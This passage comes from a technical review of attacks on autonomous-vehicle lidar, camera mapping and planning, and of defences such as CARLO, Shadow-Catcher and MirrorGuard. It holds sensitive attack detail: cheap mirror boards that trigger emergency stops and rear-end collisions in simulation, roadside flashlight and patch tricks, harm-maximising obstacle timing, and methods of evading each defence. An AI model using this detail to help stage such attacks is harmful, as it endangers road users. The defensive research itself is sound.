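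Wan and colleagues found the flaw in Apollo 5.0 and confirmed it in 6.0, the latest version at the time. Autoware had a similar flaw, with even more cautious settings. Wan and colleagues also cite a video of a Waymo vehicle that got stuck for more than ten minutes near traffic cones that weren't blocking its way. They suspect the planner because the vehicle's display showed its surroundings correctly, but Waymo published no official cause. The vehicle called a remote operator twice, which made things worse, and a road crew eventually came.

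The boxes in these tests were real, but the width calculation would be the same for false ones. An attacker who can't place a false obstacle in the lane might therefore get the same result by placing one at the roadside. Zhang and colleagues list this among the unexplored attacks. A defence that examined only the vehicle's own lane would miss this attack, although in the example above, deleting either obstacle would free the vehicle.

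### Detours and unreachable goals

In open space a robot can drive around a false obstacle, so the attack only delays it. In *Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Szvoren, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attacker could delay a robot with a single false obstacle. They assumed that the attacker had already compromised the robot's software, knew its map and destination, and could write directly to its cost map. They chose the obstacle's position to make the new path as long as possible without blocking every path.

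In a simulated warehouse with 23 destinations, the attack delayed a small wheeled robot by 17.8 seconds on average, or 36%. Szvoren and colleagues then tested a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, on three small courses. In a tunnel, the false obstacle forced the robot to take a different route and the trip took 86% longer. The delay was just under 10% at a T-shaped wall and less than 2% on a course with a simple turn, because the alternative path on that course was almost as short.

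Szvoren and colleagues counted every attack on the real robot as a success, including the one that delayed it by only a quarter of a second. The length of the delay is therefore a better measure of harm than the success rate. A road between kerbs is more like the tunnel than the turn, because a car usually has few ways around a blocked lane.

The delay also depended on when the obstacle appeared. An obstacle that appeared near the start of the route usually caused a smaller delay because the robot could change course with little backtracking. One that appeared after the robot had passed the spot had no effect. In the simulation, 8.7% of attacks failed because the obstacle appeared too late or was badly placed. An obstacle does the most harm when it appears after the robot has committed to a narrow passage but before it has reached the obstacle's location.

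These results show how the planner responds to a false obstacle that stays in the map, but not whether an attacker could put one there through the sensors or whether later measurements would clear it.

A false road boundary can make a destination unreachable. Some vehicles map the road as they drive, using a neural network that predicts road edges and lane lines from camera images. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that these networks are biased towards predicting symmetrical roads. If a bright flashlight or a printed patch at the roadside disturbs the view of a turn, the network often draws a straight edge across the turn, mirroring the edge on the other side of the road. A passing vehicle that hides the start of the turn can cause the same error by accident.

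Lou and colleagues tested the effect on 100 scenes from nuScenes in which one side of the road forks, merges or turns away. They gave the resulting maps to a planner based on A*. Without an attack, the planner failed to reach at least one of its goals in 27% of the scenes. With either the flashlight or the patch, the figure rose to 44%.

A variant of the attack had the opposite effect to a false obstacle and was probably more dangerous. It moved the predicted road edge outwards, so the map showed ground beyond the road as drivable. The share of scenes in which a planned path crossed the real road edge rose from 10% to 27% with the flashlight and to 21% with the patch.

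Lou and colleagues tried both attacks on a real test vehicle in eight scenes. The network drew a straight road in all eight scenes with the flashlight and in seven with the patch, compared with one without an attack. Moving the edge outwards worked in only three scenes with the flashlight and two with the patch. They checked only the maps in these tests, so the evidence for effects on planning comes entirely from recorded data.

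Adding lidar and retraining the network on more asymmetrical roads each weakened the attack but didn't stop it. Clearing false cells from the occupancy grid wouldn't help, because the false road edge comes from the network that maps the road.

### How hard the vehicle has to brake

When a vehicle can't drive around an obstacle, it has to brake. The deceleration it needs, *a*, depends on its speed *v* and the distance *d* in which it must stop:

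***a* = *v*² / (2*d*)**

The table shows the result at 10 metres per second, first if the vehicle brakes at once and then if it brakes after a half-second delay, during which it travels five metres.

| Obstacle appears at | Braking at once | Braking after half a second |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 2 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| 10 m | 5 m/s² | 10 m/s² |
| 5 m | 10 m/s² | no distance left |

Passengers would barely notice braking at 2 m/s², but 5 m/s² is hard braking and 10 m/s² is about the limit for tyres on a dry road. The required deceleration rises with the square of speed, so doubling the speed quadruples it. A car travelling at 20 m/s must brake at 8 m/s² to stop for an obstacle 25 metres away. The false wall that Sato and colleagues projected in front of a car at 60 km/h would have required about 5.6 m/s² at the same distance.

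When a vehicle brakes for a false obstacle, the main danger is a collision from behind, because there is no real obstacle to hit. If both vehicles are travelling at 10 metres per second and the following driver brakes equally hard but starts 1.5 seconds later, the gap shrinks by 15 metres, so a driver following more closely than that will hit the vehicle in front.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the close obstacles needed to cause hard braking are also the hardest to fake. Against a modern lidar, an attacker is therefore more likely to cause an unnecessary stop than hard braking. Mirrors are an exception because they reflect real surfaces.

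### Mirror tests on a real car

Yahia and colleagues tested mirrors against a Kia Soul electric car that ran Autoware and had a lidar on its roof. They mounted 30-centimetre square mirror tiles on a board at the edge of an intersection in a closed car park. The equipment cost about 60 US dollars. They varied the number of tiles and tilted the board by 30, 45 or 60 degrees.

A driver first steered the car past the mirrors while Yahia and colleagues recorded what Autoware detected:

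| Tiles | Mirror area | Occupancy grid | Object detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 m² | Thin line of occupied cells behind the mirror | "Unknown" object, low confidence |
| 4 | 0.36 m² | Dense cluster | Car, 65% confidence |
| 6 | 0.54 m² | Area about the size of a car | Car, 74% confidence |

Yahia and colleagues give the largest mirror area as 0.6 m². According to a formula they fitted to their measurements, doubling the mirror's area multiplies the number of false points by about 2.4.

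The "unknown" label didn't protect the vehicle, because the rest of the software still treated the object as an obstacle. A defence therefore can't rely on the detector labelling a false obstacle "unknown".

For the driving tests, Yahia and colleagues used all six tiles and let Autoware drive at 8 km/h, with a safety driver on board. Whenever the attack produced a false obstacle, the car stopped. The tilt of the mirrors determined when:

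- At 30 degrees, the obstacle appeared only when the car was within a few metres of the mirrors and almost at the midpoint of its turn. The car stopped abruptly.
- At 45 degrees, the obstacle appeared as the car entered the turn, and the car stopped partway round.
- At 60 degrees, the obstacle appeared before the turn. Autoware labelled it "unknown" and still made a full stop.

The car was moving so slowly that it could have stopped within two metres by braking at only 1.2 m/s². The abrupt stop at 30 degrees was therefore probably due to how Autoware carries out an emergency stop, rather than a lack of room. All the tests used one type of spinning lidar in clear, dry weather, so they provide little evidence about the effect of mirrors on a fast road.

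Mirrors could also hide a real obstacle. When Yahia and colleagues placed one in front of a traffic cone, the lidar received no returns from the cone, and Autoware marked the cone's cells as free. A defence that discards every return from a mirror would still leave the cone missing from the map.

Yahia and colleagues report a collision, but only in simulation. They used their measurements to add false points to the lidar data of a simulated car approaching a T-junction, with a second car behind it. The first car braked at roughly 7 m/s², going from just over 25 km/h to a standstill in about a second, and the second car ran into it.

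The simulation was repeated with three mirror arrangements, which produced about 200, 55 and 25 false points. Each run ended in an emergency stop and a collision, so an eightfold difference in the number of points did not change the outcome. The collisions also depended on the second car, which followed a basic rule for keeping its distance. A human driver might have left more room or reacted sooner, but might also have been distracted.

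### Which errors reach the brakes

In many vehicles, an error in the object list must pass through tracking and prediction before it affects the planner. Tracking software links detections across frames, and prediction software estimates where each tracked object will go. Zhang and colleagues followed the attacks in their survey through both stages and recorded the conditions under which each error gets through.

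Errors that last only one frame often fade. Trackers commonly use a Kalman filter, which combines each new measurement with an estimate based on earlier ones, so a single bad frame has limited influence. Apollo also smooths the paths of tracked objects and may skip prediction for objects that barely move. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker found it much harder to sustain a prediction error for six frames than for one.

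Errors from a single sensor tend to have less effect when the software combines data from several. Of the survey's 59 attacks on object detection or positioning, researchers had evaluated only four against software that does this, so the other 55 results may overstate the danger to a vehicle with several kinds of sensor. Errors far from the vehicle also matter less, because it has time to collect better data before it must react.

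Tracking and prediction can also make an error worse. A tracker is designed to bridge short gaps in detection, so if the detector reports a false car in most frames, the tracker may turn it into a continuous object. The prediction software then projects that object's movement forward. If the false car seems to be moving into the vehicle's lane from a medium distance, the software may forecast a collision close by, and the planner will brake hard.

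Zhang and colleagues consider this more feasible than faking an object directly in front of the vehicle. The attacker doesn't have to place false points at close range, but must keep a moving false obstacle steady over many frames, which is difficult against a lidar with randomised timing.

Wrong labels can spread in a similar way. Using recorded nuScenes data, Zhang and colleagues changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker dropped the car and started tracking it as a new object, which didn't yet have enough history for a prediction. The real car disappeared from the forecast even though the sensors had measured it correctly.

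Errors in the vehicle's own position are especially hard to contain, because detection, prediction and planning all rely on the same position estimate. In another demonstration on recorded data, an error of less than a metre led the system to predict that another vehicle would accelerate towards the autonomous one. Zhang and colleagues chose these cases to show what can happen, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often it would happen.

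An occupancy grid has no tracker to filter out brief errors, so it depends on its update rule to remove them. In OctoMap, two hits make a cell look occupied, and a 10 Hz lidar can record both in successive scans, a tenth of a second apart.

### When brief errors don't fade

Ganiuly and colleagues found that even very brief false obstacles can trigger the brakes. They simulated two common safety controllers, an emergency braking system and an adaptive cruise control that keeps a set distance from the car ahead. They inserted errors directly into the detector's output instead of simulating laser pulses or mirrors, so their figures describe how the controllers react once an attack has worked, not how often an attacker would succeed.

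In 720 runs without errors, the emergency brake fired only for real hazards. When Ganiuly and colleagues added a false obstacle on a highway, the brake fired in 41.8% of runs. In almost three quarters of those cases, the obstacle had lasted less than 0.3 seconds. Deceleration exceeded 6.5 m/s² in 29.4% of the false stops.

This result is compatible with the survey's finding that brief errors fade, because the two concern different designs. The simulated emergency brake acted as soon as the time to collision fell below its threshold, without first checking whether the obstacle persisted. When Ganiuly and colleagues required an obstacle to persist for three frames, false braking fell by 63.7%. At ten frames per second, waiting for two extra frames delays braking for a real obstacle by 0.2 seconds, in which a car moving at 10 metres per second travels two metres.

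Errors in estimated distance also affected the controllers. When the software underestimated the distance to other vehicles, emergency braking became 46.2% more frequent. Overestimating the distance by 20% delayed highway braking by an average of half a second. An attacker who uses repeating patterns to deceive a stereo camera could cause either error.

Missing obstacles caused the worst results. When the car ahead disappeared from the detector's output for more than 0.4 seconds on the highway, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision, whereas none of the runs with a false obstacle did. After the missing car reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and braked 0.6 seconds late on average. A defence that mistakenly deleted the car ahead for half a second could have the same effect.

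### Small errors at the wrong moment

Even shorter gaps can be dangerous. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) searched for errors that would make a simulated vehicle crash while its perception still scored well on standard measures. They let the software miss other vehicles in some frames or misplace them slightly, but added no false obstacles, so their results are most relevant to defences that delete or move real objects.

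The researchers tested two planners, one that calculates an optimal path and one that follows a fixed path and adjusts its speed to the traffic. Before the search, they tuned the system until it could handle the usual errors of a leading detector. In each of five driving scenarios, it had no collisions across 100 random samples of those errors.

The search still found crashes in all five. In a left turn across oncoming traffic, the vehicle crashed after the software missed one of 390 detections and misplaced the others by an average of six centimetres. The perception data from that run scored 0.98 out of 1 on the standard nuScenes measure. In most of the crashes, the perception data scored higher than 99% of the same detector's results on real recordings.

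In most of the crashes, the errors occurred when the two vehicles were close together. Some errors shifted the other vehicle's reported position a little at a time, which misled the tracker. Small random changes to the errors usually prevented the crash, so ordinary sensor noise is unlikely to reproduce any particular crash. Sadeghi and colleagues couldn't estimate how likely such failures are overall.

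This makes it hard to judge a defence by its average rate of false removal. In that left turn, losing 0.3% of the detections of real vehicles was enough to cause a crash, so a defence that keeps 99.7% of them can still be unsafe.

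## Testing returns against line of sight, shadows and reflections

A defence can limit false removals by deleting only returns that no real object could have produced. Lidar data can help identify them because a solid object stops the beams that hit it, hides the ground behind it and returns more points the closer it is. The standard map update does not check for these effects because it treats each return as separate evidence.

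Between 2020 and 2023, researchers built three defences on these facts. Each one checks the lidar points in and around every box that a detector has drawn around an object, and deletes the boxes that fail. This removes false objects from the object list, but the false returns stay in the point cloud and still fill cells of the occupancy grid. The check also misses any false obstacle that the detector did not box. A newer defence, designed for mirrors, avoids both problems by removing the false returns before they reach the detector or the grid.

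### Beams that pass through a car

The oldest of these defences, CARLO, comes from *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, the 2020 paper in which Sun and colleagues injected up to 200 false points. To find out why detectors accept so few points as a car, they took the points of 100 real cars that were partly hidden behind other objects and moved them to 5 to 8 metres in front of the vehicle. They did the same with 100 cars that had been more than 30 metres away. Three detectors reported a car every time, almost always with nearly the same confidence as before the move.

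A distant or half-hidden car has a good reason for returning few points. A car six metres ahead with nothing in front of it has no such reason. If it returns only a few points, most of the beams aimed at it must have carried on to whatever lies behind. CARLO measures this in two ways. One divides the box into cells 25 centimetres across and counts those that a beam has crossed:

**free-space ratio = free cells in the box / all cells in the box**

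The bodywork of a real car stops lidar beams, so they cross only a small share of its bounding box, whereas they cross much of the box around a sparse fake. The shares for real and fake cars didn't overlap in the data that Sun and colleagues used to set the threshold, even when they allowed for slightly misplaced boxes. But tracing the beams took about 100 milliseconds per vehicle, as long as a whole scan takes at ten scans a second.

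The other measure only requires counting points:

**penetration ratio = returns behind the box / all returns in the box's directions**

Suppose 2,000 beams point towards the box and an attacker replaces 200 of them. If all the others hit something behind the box, the penetration ratio is 0.9. Calculating this ratio takes 5 milliseconds, but it is less reliable than the free-space ratio because ground points get mixed in when the box is slightly off. CARLO therefore uses the penetration ratio to decide the clear cases and calculates the free-space ratio only for the rest, which reduces the average time to 8.5 milliseconds per vehicle.

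Sun and colleagues tested CARLO on KITTI, a set of driving recordings from Karlsruhe. It cut the average success rate of their own attack from about 80% to 5.5%. At least 99.5% of the boxes it rejected were false, and the real vehicles among them were all at least 40 metres away. Every test scan contained a false car, which inflates the 99.5%. That figure allows for roughly one wrongly deleted vehicle per 200 scans, or one every 20 seconds at ten scans a second. Those errors would continue when nobody is attacking, with no benefit to offset them.

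Later work found several ways around CARLO. According to *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), it protects only the area close in front of the vehicle. Farther out, attacks succeeded about as often as with no defence. A false car that approaches from far away can therefore be tracked for many frames before CARLO rejects it. More seriously, the same paper reports that CARLO treats false points behind a real object as beams that passed through it, and so deletes the real object. *You Can't See Me* (2022) likewise found that more objects were missed with CARLO than with the detector alone.

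CARLO also depends on the attacker not being able to inject many points. Sun and colleagues wrote that no test of this kind could recognise a false car made of around 1,500 well-placed points, and that braking would then be safer. Sato and colleagues later injected more than 6,000 points into the VLP-16, the same sensor on which Sun and colleagues had measured a limit of 200. On newer lidars with randomised timing, an attacker can't build such a dense shape, so the ratios should still be informative.

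An attacker who sends false data by radio has no such limit. In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023), the attacker shared a fabricated scan in which no beam passed through the false object. CARLO did little better than random guessing, and the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time.

### Missing shadows

CARLO works poorly for pedestrians and cyclists because it relies on a real vehicle returning many points. In the KITTI recordings, a pedestrian returns 206 points on average and a cyclist 174, about as many as the attacker could inject. In *Shadow-Catcher*, Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020) used the lidar shadow, the region behind an object that no beam can reach, because it doesn't depend on the object's own points. They went through 120 KITTI scenes by hand and found shadows for 597 of 607 objects.

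Each false point replaces the real measurement on its beam, so false points cast a kind of shadow. But 200 points spread over ten degrees leave gaps, and beams that pass through the gaps hit the ground behind the false obstacle. These ground returns are clearly visible close to the vehicle, where lidar measures the ground densely.

To find where the shadow should be, Shadow-Catcher draws lines from the lidar past the corners of the detected box and takes the outermost two as its sides. Its length follows from similar triangles:

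**shadow length = *d* × *h* / (*H* − *h*)**

Here *d* is the distance to the far side of the object, *h* its height and *H* the height of the lidar. With a lidar 2 metres above the road, a car 1.5 metres high whose far side is 8 metres away casts a shadow 24 metres long. The software then examines only the first 20 centimetres above the ground, which leaves out tree branches and signs.

A real shadow often contains a few stray points, so an "empty or not" rule would reject many real objects. Shadow-Catcher gives each point two weights instead. One is highest at the end of the shadow nearest the object, the other along the centre line, and both halve at a steady rate towards the far end and the sides. The anomaly score rescales the average product of the two:

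**score = (average of *w*₁ × *w*₂ − *w*ₘᵢₙ²) / (1 − *w*ₘᵢₙ²)**

Here, *w*ₘᵢₙ is the lowest weight a point can have. The score is 1 if all the points lie in the middle of the near end, where a real shadow should have none, and 0 if they all lie at the far corners. A score above 0.2 counts as suspicious.

Hau and colleagues placed false cars, pedestrians and cyclists 5 to 8 metres in front of the vehicle in 600 scenes. Shadow-Catcher flagged 94% of them, along with 6.9% of the real objects. Checking an object took between 3 and 21 milliseconds on average. Most of the false alarms came from objects standing in front of something larger, such as a person in front of a van, because the van's returns fall where the person's shadow should be. Hau and colleagues consider these errors minor because the vehicle still detects the van. The errors are minor for braking, but the planner would then predict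 the movement of a parked van instead of a person about to step into the road.

Because the score is an average, an attacker can push it above the threshold with one well-placed point in a real object's shadow. Hau and colleagues anticipated this and added a classifier based on how the points cluster. A false object's shadow usually contains several dense clusters of ground returns, while a tampered real shadow remains mostly empty. The classifier distinguished the two with about 96% accuracy. In the typical case, where the real shadow was otherwise empty, an attacker needed at least 200 extra points to fool it.

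The method works at distances up to about 10 metres. In KITTI, a patch of ground 2 metres square returns an average of 859 points at 5 to 10 metres, but only 288 at 10 to 15 metres. At the longer distance, there are so few ground returns to suppress that 200 false points can produce a convincing shadow. Hau and colleagues accept that no defence of this kind would work against an attacker who matched the lidar's point density.

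Shadows can also deceive detectors directly. *Invisible but Detected* (Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses materials lidar measures poorly to create a shadow with no object in front of it, and detectors report an object there. Shadow-Catcher accepts an empty shadow as proof that an object is real, so it would probably accept this false object. An occupancy grid should be less affected, because missing ground returns leave cells unknown rather than occupied.

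### Local shape and point density

The number of points on a real car falls as the car gets farther away, so a nearby car with few points is suspicious. A fixed rule based on this would also reject real cars that are nearby but partly hidden. In *Exorcising "Wraith"*, Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2023) instead trained a neural network to learn the relation. They called the network a local objectness predictor, where "objectness" means how likely something is to belong to a real object.

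The predictor divides the scene into vertical columns one metre square. For each column that overlaps a detected box, it uses the points inside, including their distance from the lidar, to predict whether they are part of a real object. The defence deletes the box if the predictor classifies no more than half of these columns as real (60% in a stricter version). Training requires no examples of attacks, because the labels come from the boxes around real objects in an ordinary driving dataset.

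Voting uses a second weakness in false cars. Attackers arrange their points to raise the detector's confidence in the whole object, but individual parts of it often look wrong.

Xiao and colleagues tested three kinds of attack on three detectors. In most cases the predictor removed at least 70% of the false cars, while the best earlier defence removed less than 30% for a similar loss of accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with CARLO's original result, but the tests used different attacks and settings, and CARLO did better against the attack Sun and colleagues had designed it for. In normal driving, CARLO lowered one detector's average precision, a combined score for finding real objects and avoiding false ones, from 72.3% to between 67.9% and 72.0%, depending on the setting. The predictor raised that score slightly, probably because it also deleted some of the detector's ordinary mistakes.

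The predictor held up fairly well against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack to pass it. When the attacker had full access to both networks, the success rate against one detector fell from 45% to between 12% and 22%, depending on the version of the predictor. In a simulation with Apollo, the vehicle braked suddenly for a false car in 2 of 15 runs without the defence and in none with it, but that is too few runs to show much about driving. All of these attacks used at most 200 points, so the tests don't cover the denser shapes that became possible on older sensors in 2023.

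The predictor is least certain about distant vehicles. Xiao and colleagues argue that an occasional wrong deletion does little damage, because tracking software typically adds a new object after 6 consecutive frames but drops an existing one only after 60 missed frames, or two seconds at 30 frames a second. Not all software has this delay, and in highway simulations by Ganiuly and colleagues, even a brief loss of the car ahead could cause a collision.

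*Adversarial robustness analysis of LiDAR-included models in autonomous driving* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests how smooth the points are. The test addresses a different attack, in which extra points above a real car make the detector miss the car.

### Why a mirror image passes these tests

The mirror attack of Yahia and colleagues injects nothing, so it leaves none of the gaps that these defences detect. In the earlier example, a van's reflection appears 16 metres away. Every beam that reaches the image stops there, as it would on a real van. The number of points fits an object at 16 metres because the light has travelled that far. The edges of the mirror cut off part of the image, but a wall or another car could hide part of a real van in the same way.

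In *MirrorGuard*, Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) ran CARLO's and Shadow-Catcher's tests on 191 mirror images of a vehicle from the original road recordings. CARLO's test flagged none of them when the box fitted the image tightly. Shadow-Catcher's flagged 68% at one setting, but it also flagged every simulated real vehicle at a similar distance, so it couldn't tell reflections from real vehicles. Bouferroum and colleagues had to rebuild both tests from the published descriptions. Hau and colleagues hadn't published one of Shadow-Catcher's settings, so Bouferroum and colleagues tried a range of values for it, but none worked.

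Another existing defence flags returns that are too bright, as injected laser pulses often are. Mirror returns are unusually dim, so the test ranked a mirror return as more suspicious than an ordinary one only 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

### Three constraints on a mirror image

MirrorGuard uses three physical facts about a flat mirror. First, the beam must have crossed the mirror's surface on its way to the point where the lidar reports a return. Let *p* be the position of that point as measured from the lidar, *m* the centre of the mirror, and *n* the direction at right angles to its surface. The beam crosses the plane of the mirror at a fraction *λ* of the distance to the reported point:

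***λ* = (*m* · *n*) / (*p* · *n*)**

The crossing point is *x* = *λp*. For a return to be a reflection, this point must lie between the lidar and the reported position, and within the edges of the mirror:

**0 < *λ* < 1**

**|(*x* − *m*) · *u*| ≤ half the mirror's width**

**|(*x* − *m*) · *v*| ≤ half the mirror's height**

Here *u* and *v* are the directions along the mirror's width and height. If the mirror is 10 metres away and an image appears at 16 metres on the same beam, *λ* is 10/16, or about 0.63, so the return could be a reflection. For a pedestrian 8 metres away, in front of the mirror, *λ* is 1.25, so the return is real.

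Second, a mirror is opaque, so a beam that hits it can't continue to anything behind it. A return that meets the conditions above therefore can't have come straight from an object. This test is hard to apply because lidar data doesn't identify which surfaces are mirrors or exactly where their edges are, and a beam at the edge may hit both the mirror and the background.

Third, the light strikes the mirror twice, once on the way out and once on the way back, and loses some of its power each time:

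**brightness of the image ≈ *ρ*² × *ε* × brightness of the object**

The mirror reflects a fraction *ρ* of the light, and *ε* covers smaller effects such as the angle and the sensor's calibration. A mirror that reflects 90% of the light would leave 81% after two reflections, one on the way out and one on the way back. The mirror images in the road recordings were much darker, at 14% to 17% of the brightness of other objects at the same distance. That comparison also depends on how dark the reflected vehicle was, so it doesn't measure *ρ*.

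Bouferroum and colleagues switched some of the tests off to see what each contributed on the real recordings:

| Tests in use | False returns removed | Share of removals that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror outline only | 96.8% | 58.4% |
| Outline and opacity | 97.2% | 90.6% |
| Complete filter | 96.3% | 98.3% |

The outline finds nearly all the false returns but takes many real ones with them. The other tests mainly protect real objects.

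### From a suspicious surface to a deleted return

The filter begins each scan by removing the ground and grouping the remaining returns into clusters. It then looks for clusters that could be a mirror, which must be flat, nearly vertical, 2 to 18 metres away and contain at least 80 returns. The main search also requires the surface to be at least three times as bright as other things at the same distance. The mirror boards in the recordings were 4 to 13 times as bright, even though the images in them were dark. This stage only identifies possible mirrors, and many ordinary surfaces pass it.

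Next, the filter looks for clusters behind a suspected mirror. At least half of a cluster's returns must lie in directions that the mirror covers, and at least half must lie between 0.2 and 2.5 metres above the ground. The opacity test must also find at least half of the cluster's returns behind a bright board, no more than 19 metres beyond it along the beam.

A cluster that passes still has to persist. The filter follows it from scan to scan and normally requires at least four sightings, which take 0.3 seconds at ten scans a second. (Small clusters that fit a stricter description need only two.) After four sightings, a very dark cluster is confirmed at once, while a brighter one needs a high enough score:

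**score = min(*n*, 30) × overlap × ln(1 + size) / (√distance × [1 + (*b* / 0.25)²])**

The score rises with the number of sightings *n*, the share of the cluster that lies within the mirror's outline, and the number of returns. It falls with distance and with the relative brightness *b*, so a brighter cluster has to stay in view longer. The filter sets its two cut-offs, one for darkness and one for the score, during the first six seconds of a drive with a new sensor. It needs no labelled data, but the filter doesn't start if no suitable cluster turns up in that time. Calibrated on each of the nine road recordings in turn, it removed between 95.2% and 96.4% of false returns.

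Once the filter has confirmed an image, it also deletes neighbouring returns at a similar distance within the mirror's outline. It restores returns that turn out to lie outside the outline, and it keeps tracking the image through scans in which detection fails. The cleaned point cloud then goes to the detector, the tracker and the occupancy grid. Deleting returns doesn't show whether the cells behind the mirror are occupied or free, so a planner should treat them as unknown.

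Without a delay, the first few scans of a false obstacle would reach the planner before confirmation. MirrorGuard therefore holds back returns for half a second if they come from directions covered by a bright suspected mirror or by recent deletions. On the road recordings, it held back an average of 4.9% of each scan. In the driving tests, held returns reached Autoware 0.73 seconds after their scan, compared with 0.13 seconds for all others.

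The hold also delays returns from real obstacles, which the removal figures don't measure. Someone walking in front of a suspected mirror is in the same direction as the mirror, so the filter holds their returns too. At 30 km/h, the vehicle travels 6.1 metres before it receives them. The hold raises the share of false returns removed from 94.9% to 96.3%. Bouferroum and colleagues found that the filter held nothing back in 25 simulated drives without a mirror, but a real street has many more flat, bright surfaces than their simulated junction.

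### Results on recordings and in simulated traffic

The main test used the nine recordings that Yahia and colleagues had made while driving past mirrors at about 8 km/h. Bouferroum and colleagues labelled every return in 224 scans by hand. MirrorGuard removed 96.31% of the false vehicle's returns, and 98.30% of everything it removed was a reflection. It started removing them within one scan of the false vehicle's first appearance. It wrongly removed 483 of 22.9 million other returns.

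Most of those 22.9 million returns were far from any mirror, so the filter was unlikely to delete them by mistake. Behind the suspected mirrors, where mistakes are most likely, the filter deleted 48 of 33,906 genuine returns, or 0.14%. A detector found 3,296 real objects in the unfiltered data and 3,275 of them after filtering, a slightly larger loss of 0.6%. Whether that loss matters depends on which objects disappeared and when, as the crashes found by Sadeghi and colleagues showed.

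City driving without an attack gives a better idea of how often MirrorGuard wrongly removes real returns in everyday use. In two public recordings totalling 459 scans, it removed none of the 64,006 returns from objects on the vehicle's path. Off the path it removed at most 0.013% of returns, in three incidents that all involved real objects that were dark. At ten scans a second, the recordings would last less than a minute, so they provide little evidence about rare errors.

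The filter reduced the cells filled by the false vehicle from an average of 9.8 per scan to 2.0, but even a few leftover cells can be enough to block a lane. Deleting every hand-labelled false return would still have left 0.7.

Autoware's planner did not react to the leftover returns. Bouferroum and colleagues connected it to the driving simulator CARLA and had it turn right past a mirror that reflected the approaching vehicle. They tested two mirror angles and, in extra runs at one angle, added a car behind.

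| Simulated drive | Stops, mirror at 45° | Stops, mirror at 60° | Rear-end collisions, 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mirror, MirrorGuard on | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| Board present, reflection switched off | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 4 |
| Mirror, no defence | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 5 |
| Mirror, MirrorGuard on | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 |

The runs without a reflection show that the reflected image, not the board, caused the stops. At 45°, the undefended vehicle typically stood still for less than a second before moving off, but the car behind took 1.75 seconds to react and hit it in all ten runs. Runs at the same angle differed only in when the driving software started, so the ten collisions are closer to one result repeated than to results from ten different traffic situations. Nobody has yet driven a real car with the filter switched on.

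MirrorGuard took an average of 59 milliseconds per scan on a server processor without a graphics card, and finished 98.9% of scans within the 100 milliseconds available. Of five machine-learning models trained on the labelled recordings for comparison, the best removed 98.4% of the false returns, slightly more than MirrorGuard, but with slightly lower precision. On recordings with a mirror angle outside the range of its training data, that model removed 50%, while MirrorGuard, whose rules come from geometry, removed 96.6%.

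### How an attacker could get past MirrorGuard

An attacker who knows how the filter works could try to make the reflected image brighter. Choosing a pale car to reflect isn't enough, because paint that looks bright to the eye can be dark at the laser's wavelength. In one recording, the reflection of a white car was as dark as the others. Bouferroum and colleagues therefore raised the brightness artificially. At about twice the recorded level, the filter removed 89% of the false returns on the real recordings and 82% in simulation, and the simulated vehicle still didn't stop.

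For even brighter images, they suggest switching off the darkness tests. The filter then removed 89% of the false returns on the recordings, even when the images were 100 times brighter, and 98% of its deletions were correct. In simulation it removed 80%. An operator has to choose this setting in advance, and it also lowers the removal rate against ordinary mirrors.

An attacker could also place the image beside a real object, hoping the filter deletes both. In simulation, a pedestrian lost at most 7.2% of their returns and a car 1.2%. A car as dark as the image kept all its returns if it stood at least 3 metres away. Making the mirror harder to find helped the attacker only a little, as the filter still removed 89% of the false returns when three quarters of the board's own returns were missing.

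Changing the type of reflector is more promising for an attacker. MirrorGuard assumes a single stationary flat mirror, so it doesn't cover curved mirrors, moving mirrors or a beam that bounces off two mirrors in turn. Bouferroum and colleagues cite an existing attack on lidar positioning that uses a motor-driven mirror. The filter also doesn't recover real objects that a mirror hides, such as the traffic cone that disappeared in the tests by Yahia and colleagues.

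Nobody has tested the filter systematically beside glass buildings or on wet roads, where reflections occur without an attacker. Nor has anyone tested it in rain or fog. Capraru, Lupu and colleagues point out in *Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving* that research on lidar spoofing and its defences in general has largely ignored the weather.

Even with a flat, still mirror, the filter works only under certain conditions. The mirror must be large enough to return a recognisable flat surface (the smallest tested was 0.18 square metres) and must stand out as bright against its surroundings. The image must lie no more than 19 metres behind the mirror and stay in view long enough for the filter to confirm it, which is harder at higher speeds. On a straight simulated road at up to 30 km/h, the image appeared in at least four scans on every drive, and the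 filter removed it. At 35 km/h, with the mirror at 45° or 60°, the filter missed the image on one drive in five at each angle because the image appeared in only three scans. On those drives, the image was also too brief for Autoware's tracker, which reported it at most once.

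## Clearing false obstacles through repeated observation

If a false obstacle gets past the physical tests, the map can still clear it once the attack stops and laser beams cross its cells again. Recovery time depends on how much evidence of occupancy the attack left and whether any beam reaches those cells.

### How long a false cell lasts

Suppose a cell starts at a probability of 0.5 and an attacker puts one false return in it in each of three scans. With the OctoMap values, each return (*p* = 0.7) adds 0.847 to the cell's log-odds. The total is 2.54, a probability of 0.93. Each beam that later passes through (*p* = 0.4) subtracts 0.405:

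**2.54 − 6 × 0.405 = 0.11 (still occupied)**

**2.54 − 7 × 0.405 = −0.30 (free, with a probability of 0.43)**

Undoing three scans of false evidence therefore takes seven scans of correct evidence. At ten scans a second, with one crossing per scan, the cell stays marked as occupied for about 0.7 seconds after the attack ends.

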